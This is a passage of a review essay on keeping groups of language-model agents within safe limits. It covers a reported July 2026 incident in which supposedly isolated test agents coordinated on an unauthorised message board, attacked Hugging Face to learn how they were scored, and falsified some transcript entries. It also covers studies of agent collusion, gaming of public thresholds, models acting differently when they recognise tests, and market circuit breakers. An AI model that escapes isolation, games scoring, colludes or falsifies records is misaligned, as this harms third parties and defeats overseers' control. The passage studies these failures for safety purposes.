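In July 2026, a much larger group of agents formed that nobody had meant to create. OpenAI had started tens of thousands of agents to test how well its models could exploit software vulnerabilities, and each was supposed to work in isolation. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) describe what followed in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. Wijk and Cotra work for METR, which evaluates AI systems, and Greenblatt works for Redwood Research, which studies AI safety.

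About 1,200 agents found a way to communicate and exchanged over 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised message board. About 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. About 95% of the agents involved ran on a research model that OpenAI didn't intend to release, and the rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol. Many had received tasks that were impossible to solve as intended, and they looked for ways to get a passing score anyway. The agents seem to have attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scoring worked.

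The group developed its own conventions. Its members began their messages with the same two letters and used words such as HOLD and VETO to avoid interfering with each other's work. Some agents risked failing their own tasks to obtain information for the others. Once the attack was under way, over 90% of the 533 agents then active on the board joined in. The investigators judged that a single agent of similar ability, even one running for a very long time, probably couldn't have achieved some of what the group did.

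No person organised the group, so it was self-organising in the sense that its structure came from within. It is less clear whether its behaviour was emergent, because De Wolf and Holvoet do not count a group as emergent if one member directs it according to an explicit plan. One agent sent hundreds of assignments, about a tenth of all those on the board while it was active, and 9 of 30 randomly chosen agents had at some point received work that traced back to it. But most assignments came from other agents, and no single plan covered everything the group did. An OpenAI researcher noted that the agents' training included collaboration with other agents in certain cases, which may explain why they accepted assignments so readily.

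The isolation was a constraint that failed, and nobody steered the group afterwards in a way that would allow a comparison. By the morning of 12 July, many runs had ended, including those of every agent the investigators had identified as a central coordinator of the attack, and activity directed at Hugging Face had dropped considerably. The drop may have come from the loss of the coordinators, which would suggest that the attack depended on a few agents. It may also have come from the attack having produced little that helped with the scoring, which the investigators mention too. The evidence doesn't separate these two causes.

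Wijk and colleagues spent six days at OpenAI and reported several limits of their work. They couldn't run the research model themselves. They had to leave much of the analysis to GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved, and found errors in its work. About 7% of the transcripts contained entries that agents had falsified, though every case they found was a small test. Their investigation stopped at 13 July. OpenAI has since said that agents had been using unauthorised message boards in training since May and that the compromise of its own systems continued after 13 July.

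### Whether steered groups still adapt

None of the experiments described here steered a group and then changed its situation in a way the designers hadn't prepared for. The third check has therefore not been done for groups of language-model agents, though a few results come close.

Ashery and colleagues added one agent committed to the letter Q to groups of 24 that had settled on the letter M. Even without the committed agent, Llama 3.1 agents occasionally tried Q, but their groups kept returning to M. Llama 3 agents never tried Q on their own, but with the committed agent present, some of them briefly remembered only successful matches on Q. A group that looks stable can thus be easier to upset than one whose agents sometimes stray. But the experimenters hadn't steered these groups beforehand, and they measured how well a convention persists, which is different from how well a group adapts,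 since a group could keep a convention that had become harmful.

In one version of the pricing experiment, Fish and colleagues made demand vary at random. Prices stayed above the competitive level, and the first prompt still led to higher prices than the second. This was a mild test, because the prompts warned the agents that conditions would change, and the competitive and monopoly prices moved by less than 0.1%.

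When occasional resets disrupted their work, the agents in the Hugging Face incident adapted by setting up shared monitoring to inform each other. But nobody was steering them, so the incident doesn't show whether adaptation survives control. The people responsible would also have preferred a group that adapted less.

*Behavior is Not Enough* (2026) argues that different social processes can produce the same shared behaviour, so agreement can't replace a test of adaptation. If a norm rests on what the members expect of one another, they can adjust it through ordinary interaction when circumstances change. A group whose members only repeat what worked last time may look the same until then.

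The naming game could provide such a test. An experimenter could use committed agents to bring a group to M, remove those agents, and then award more points for matching on Q. She would also have to offer the higher reward for Q to a group that had reached M by itself. After two matches on M, a Llama 3.1 agent chooses M again 99.9% of the time, so the unsteered group might also stay with M. If both groups stayed, the cause would be the agents' own rule rather than the steering.

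## Can the corridor approach be applied to groups of AI agents?

The robots in the production cell stayed inside their corridor because the engineers could rely on five conditions:

1. Somebody could write down which states were acceptable.
2. The control layer could observe the behaviour that mattered.
3. It could intervene before a fault spread.
4. The robots didn't adjust their behaviour to the control layer's monitoring.
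5. The engineers knew which robots belonged to the cell.

Groups of language-model agents meet some of these conditions in some settings. How a corridor fails depends on which condition is missing.

### Writing down what is acceptable

*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes three ways a group of agents can fail. In miscoordination, agents share a goal but fail to work together. In conflict, agents with different goals fail to cooperate. In collusion, agents cooperate where people want them to compete, for example by keeping prices high. Seven risk factors can lead to these failures: unequal information, network effects, selection pressures, destabilising dynamics such as feedback loops, a lack of commitment and trust, goals or abilities that emerge only in the group, and weak security.

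Some groups are therefore meant to cooperate while others are forbidden to, so a list of forbidden actions isn't enough. The condition has to refer to the group's purpose. *Institutional AI* does this for its market with two firms and two goods by comparing concentration, the sum of the squares of the firms' market shares, with a benchmark in which each firm chooses its best output given the other's. In the benchmark, the firms would make about 47 and 27 units of a good, and the sum would be 0.54. In earlier experiments with this market, one firm often made about 80 units of a good and the other about 5, which gives (80/85)² + (5/85)² ≈ 0.89. This is 66% above the benchmark, and anything more than 50% above it counts as at least strong collusion.

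Calculating the benchmark requires knowing demand and both firms' costs. The experimenters know these because they set them, but a regulator would have to estimate them. If the estimates are wrong, the corridor will penalize honest firms or miss colluding ones.

Some dangers are much harder to define. In *Distributional AGI Safety*, Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2025) argue that artificial general intelligence, the ability to do any task people routinely do, might first appear in a network of agents that each lack it. They admit that there may be no clear moment when this happens. One sign they suggest is that the network regularly solves tasks in many fields that no member can solve alone. But they also describe four agents that together produce a financial report none of them could produce alone, and nobody would want to stop that. The two cases differ only in the range of tasks, and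 nobody has said how wide that range must be before it becomes a danger.

### Observing the behaviour

Observers can read the plans that language-model agents write, but Lee and Park (2026) conclude in *Faithful yet Collusive* that reading agents' reasoning can't be the only safeguard against collusion. They tested nine models in markets with two or three firms. The most collusive model reported its cooperative intent accurately, although the structure of its stated reasoning didn't match its behaviour. The model whose reasoning best matched its behaviour still kept prices above the competitive level.

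It is better to observe outcomes. The detector in *Institutional AI* is an ordinary program that uses only public market data. For example, it flags firms that change their output in the same direction at the same time, which doesn't require information about the agents' intentions.

Somebody still has to collect the outcomes. The operator of a single exchange can do this, but *Virtual Agent Economies* (Tomašev, Franklin et al., 2025) points out that when many people and organisations run the agents, perhaps nobody has access to the state of the whole system. Every part can then stay within its limits while the whole system leaves the corridor, as with the generators in the virtual power plant.

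### Acting in time

Trading algorithms contributed to the US flash crash of May 2010, when the stock market lost about a trillion dollars in 15 minutes. *Virtual Agent Economies* argues that people often can't oversee agents in real time, because agents can make thousands of decisions in an instant, so people must set up guardrails beforehand. Collusion leaves more time to intervene. In *Institutional AI*, the first sanction took effect around the fifth round on average and could still change how the firms divided the market.

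A supervisor that is itself a language model may be too slow to respond to a market crash. In *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?*, Wang and Saxena (2026) found that a popular trading design takes over four minutes per decision. A simple rule outside the model can act within seconds, but none of the 15 academic designs they reviewed describes a way to halt trading without waiting for the model.

### Agents that know the rules

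A robot in the production cell can't discover that its invariant says nothing about scratches. A language-model agent can read the rules and look for gaps in them. *Institutional AI* nevertheless makes the rules public, because fines deter only agents that know about them. Its condition for deterrence is

pS ≥ Δπ

Here p is the probability that collusion leads to a sanction, S is the expected cost of the sanction, and Δπ is the extra profit from colluding. If collusion earns a firm an extra $300 per round and leads to a sanction half the time, the sanction must cost at least $600.

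Agents can also use public thresholds to work out how far they can go. A fined firm can get relief only while concentration is at or below 0.65. With two firms, that permits shares of 77% and 23%, compared with 64% and 36% at the competitive benchmark. Other signals might still reveal a firm that stopped just short of the threshold. The paper names such gaming as a risk but doesn't measure it.

*Distributional AGI Safety* instead proposes withholding details of the monitoring from the agents. A compromise would be to publish the fines and keep the thresholds secret, though agents that trade every few seconds could probably find a threshold by trial and error.

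Agents may also behave differently in a test because they recognise it. Wang and Saxena showed three models a false report from 2013, when hackers used the Associated Press's Twitter account to announce explosions at the White House. Gemini 3.5 Flash sold its shares in only 28% of decisions, and most of its other replies mentioned the hack or called the report a hoax. When the researchers replaced "Barack Obama" with "the President", it sold in 96%. A supervisor who tested it on the original wording would have thought it much more careful than it was.

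### Knowing who belongs to the group

Software agents can be harder to count than robots in a factory because they are easy to copy and can start other agents. A group's membership can also change without anyone's permission. In the July 2026 attack at Hugging Face, the attackers were agents that were supposed to be working separately.

*Distributional AGI Safety* proposes giving every agent an unforgeable identifier tied to its legal owner, including agents that other agents create. Without this, if each agent may hold at most 300 shares, an owner could hold 3,000 by running ten agents. The identifier would work only in markets that required it at every entrance. It also wouldn't reveal which agents are likely to act alike, since a thousand owners may all use the same model.

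### A market with two limits

An exchange where agents trade could limit how fast the price moves and how many messages agents send. *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?* simulates a market that shows what such limits would have to handle.

Wang and Saxena gave GPT-5.6 Luna, DeepSeek V4 Flash and Gemini 3.5 Flash 300 shares and an unsourced headline about an investigation into the company. Luna sold in 77% of cases and the other two sold every time, and each sale covered all or nearly all the shares. They then simulated up to 800 agents that each made a decision every four minutes, using the frequencies measured in the models. The stock was worth $100, and other traders bought 80 shares per second for every dollar the price fell below that.

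With 400 agents, up to 120,000 shares come up for sale within four minutes, or 500 per second. The other traders buy shares that fast only when the price is about $6 too low. The average fall was larger, at about 9.6%, because orders move the price more when the market is volatile. Selling the same number of shares over ten minutes lowered the price by only 2.6%. The price fell by at least 5% in 2% of runs with 100 DeepSeek agents, 92% of runs with 200, and all runs with 300 or more.

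US exchanges already bar the price of a large stock from moving more than 5% from its average over the last five minutes, and they pause trading if it stays at that limit for 15 seconds. In 300 simulated runs with the false headline, this pause never started, because the average fell along with the price. A faster rule, which froze new orders for ten minutes when the price fell within one minute by more than three times its usual variation, reduced the average fall to 1.1%. It also caused some needless halts, about 0.6 per calm hour with 400 DeepSeek agents and 2.4 with 400 Gemini agents.

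Wang and Saxena didn't test a limit on messages, but we can estimate its effect from their numbers. A limit of one order per agent per minute would change nothing, because each agent sends only one every four minutes. A limit of one order every two seconds for the whole market would spread 400 orders over more than 13 minutes. At 150 shares per second, the price would fall by about $2.

A limit on messages could also make crashes more likely by discouraging agents from splitting their orders. About 90% of runs crashed when 200 agents each sent a single order, but none crashed when each agent split its sale into four smaller orders. The exchange should therefore limit the total number of shares that all agents sell per minute, not the number of messages.

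| Harm | Limit on price movement | Limit on message rate |
|---|---|---|
| Crash after a false headline | Catches it if it reacts within about a minute | Helps only if it applies to the whole market |
| Flood of offers and queries | Misses it | Catches it |
| Two sellers' programs driving each other's prices up | Slows it down | Slows it down |
| Steady prices above the competitive level | Misses them | Misses them |
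| A price that stays wrong because all agents read the same false report | Misses it | Misses it |

Slowing a harm down can be enough to let people catch it. Hammond and colleagues mention two pricing programs on Amazon that reacted to each other in 2011 until both had priced a biology textbook at $24 million. If each price could rise by at most 5% a day, a $100 book would take about 254 days to reach that price, and somebody would probably notice before then.

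Steady high prices are different because they involve no rapid change. The pricing agents that Fish and colleagues studied could stay near the monopoly price of 1.92 without breaking either limit. A limit on price movement could even protect collusion by giving an agent's rival time to respond to a price cut. If an agent could cut its price by only 5% each period, it would need six periods to return to the competitive price of 1.47.

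A limit on losses needs similar care. When Wang and Saxena made every agent that had lost 3% stop trading, the agents no longer deepened crashes that had started elsewhere. When agents had to sell at the same threshold instead, the rule itself caused a cascade. Each sale pushed other agents past their own limits, and the price lost more than half its value in 400 of 450 runs.

### Proposals for agent economies

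*Virtual Agent Economies* suggests putting a boundary around the whole market. Agents would trade with each other in a "sandbox economy", perhaps in their own currency, and people would control where that currency could be exchanged for ordinary money. If the agents' market crashed, people could close the exchange points before the losses reached their savings. But Tomašev and colleagues say a completely sealed economy would be useless, because its value lies in what it does for people outside. They also note that no single actor decides how open the boundary is. One firm can keep its own agents inside but can't stop competitors from connecting theirs to the ordinary economy.

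*Distributional AGI Safety* adds rules inside the boundary. Its circuit breakers come closest to the control layer in the robot cell. A program monitors warning signs, such as a sudden rise in transactions between agents. If one crosses a threshold, the program first makes trading more expensive or slows down particular agents, and in the worst case it pauses all non-essential activity. Trading resumes fully only after the anomaly has been classified and, if necessary, contained. Unlike the robots, which search for a configuration that satisfies their invariant, this system needs somebody to work out what went wrong and whether it is safe to continue.

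The same proposal would also change agents' incentives. An agent that takes on a risky task would deposit a bond and lose it if an independent AI judge found that it had acted maliciously or negligently. An agent that fills a shared database with text others have already stored would pay a higher fee, because the duplicates make everyone's searches worse. Other layers cover monitoring, regulation and the safety of individual agents. Tomašev and colleagues say that the layers are robust together only if their failures are largely uncorrelated. For example, a judge built on the same model as the agents it judges might well make the same mistakes they do.

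So far only *Institutional AI* offers an experimental test of such an institution. It represents the rules as a graph in which a firm can be active, warned, fined or suspended, with paths back to good standing. Fines start at 35% of a round's profit and rise to all of it. A detector checks the market data for collusion, and a controller moves firms between these states. Together they form an observer/controller that changes the agents' incentives without rewriting their decisions.

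The experiment used three models, alone and in mixed pairs, with 90 runs for each set of rules:

| Rules | Severe collusion | Strong or severe collusion |
|---|---|---|
| None | 50.0% | 71.1% |
| A written ban in the prompt | 44.4% | 68.9% |
| Monitoring and fines | 5.6% | 24.4% |

The written ban had no reliable effect, and GPT-5 Mini agents colluded more with it than without it. Monitoring and fines worked much better but required frequent intervention, with at least one sanction or other enforcement action in 81 of the 90 runs and 427 fines in total. The controller kept pushing the firms back into the corridor rather than leaving them to organise themselves inside a wide one. The experiment also had only two firms, both known from the start, and one operator who could see every sale. These conditions may not hold in a large open market.

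### Smaller groups or better limits?

If nobody can foresee what a group will do, that is an argument for keeping groups small or separate. A barrier between groups can contain harms that limits don't cover because their designers didn't think of them. Hammond and colleagues cite theoretical work in which chaotic behaviour becomes the norm as the number of learning agents grows, though they knew of no such behaviour in the most advanced AI systems. The simulated market also became dangerous over a narrow range of sizes, between 100 and 300 agents. *Distributional AGI Safety* therefore combines its limits with separate sub-markets, connected only by monitored gateways.

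Dividing a large market into pairs of sellers might prevent a crash but make collusion easier. In Germany, after petrol stations adopted pricing algorithms, their profit margins rose by 28% in markets with two competing stations, compared with 9% across all markets with competition.

Nor do barriers help much if the agents on both sides think alike. Ross, So and colleagues (2026), in *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems*, gave seven models the same 64 trading scenarios and measured the part of each model's trades that wasn't a response to the gap between price and value. The more capable two models were, the more these parts moved together. If their average correlation is ρ and each has variance σ², the variance of the average over N agents is

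(1 − ρ)σ²/N + ρσ²

The first term shrinks as N grows, but the second doesn't. Ross and colleagues estimated σ² at 0.021 and the second term at 0.010. Averaging over ten agents therefore lowers the variance from 0.021 to about 0.011, and averaging over a thousand lowers it only to about 0.010. Splitting the thousand agents into a hundred separate markets would still leave errors that tend to go in the same direction in every market.

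Such agreement isn't always harmful. Adding language-model traders kept the price closer to the true value when the information was accurate. But when every agent read eight comments per round claiming that the displayed value was 25–30% too high, the pricing error at full participation rose to five to seven times that of a market of random traders. The comments also told the agents to trade on a lower estimate, so some of the error came from following instructions rather than from shared misjudgement. In both cases, barriers would have to keep agents from all reading the same information, as well as limit whom they trade with.

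Using different models is another form of separation, but it helps only if the agents differ in the trait that causes the harm. *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (2026) finds that collusion is harder to sustain when agents differ in patience, because the less patient agent gains more from defecting. But in *Institutional AI*, pairs of different models colluded about as much as pairs of identical ones, and a mixture of three models still crashed Wang and Saxena's market in 92% of runs with 200 agents.

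The case for limits is strongest where the harm is known. In all 15 variations that Wang and Saxena simulated with 400 agents, the fast freeze and the loss limit together kept price falls within about one percentage point of those in a market without agents. The agents could be fast and all run on the same model. But the designers of these controls knew what kind of crash to expect, and the simulation covered only one stock for one hour.

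Harms that appear only above a certain group size, and that limits developed on smaller groups fail to catch, would be evidence for keeping groups small. The case for limits would be stronger if the rate of serious harm stayed low as groups grew, even when the agents profited from getting around the rules and outsiders chose the disturbances. An experimenter could compare 800 agents in one market with the same 800 split across eight separate markets, running both setups with and without limits. *Magentic Marketplace* (2025), an open-source environment in which agents search, negotiate and pay, might be a starting point. The experimenter would have to run the separate markets once with a shared news feed and once with independent ones, or she couldn't tell whether a difference came from group size or from what the agents had read.
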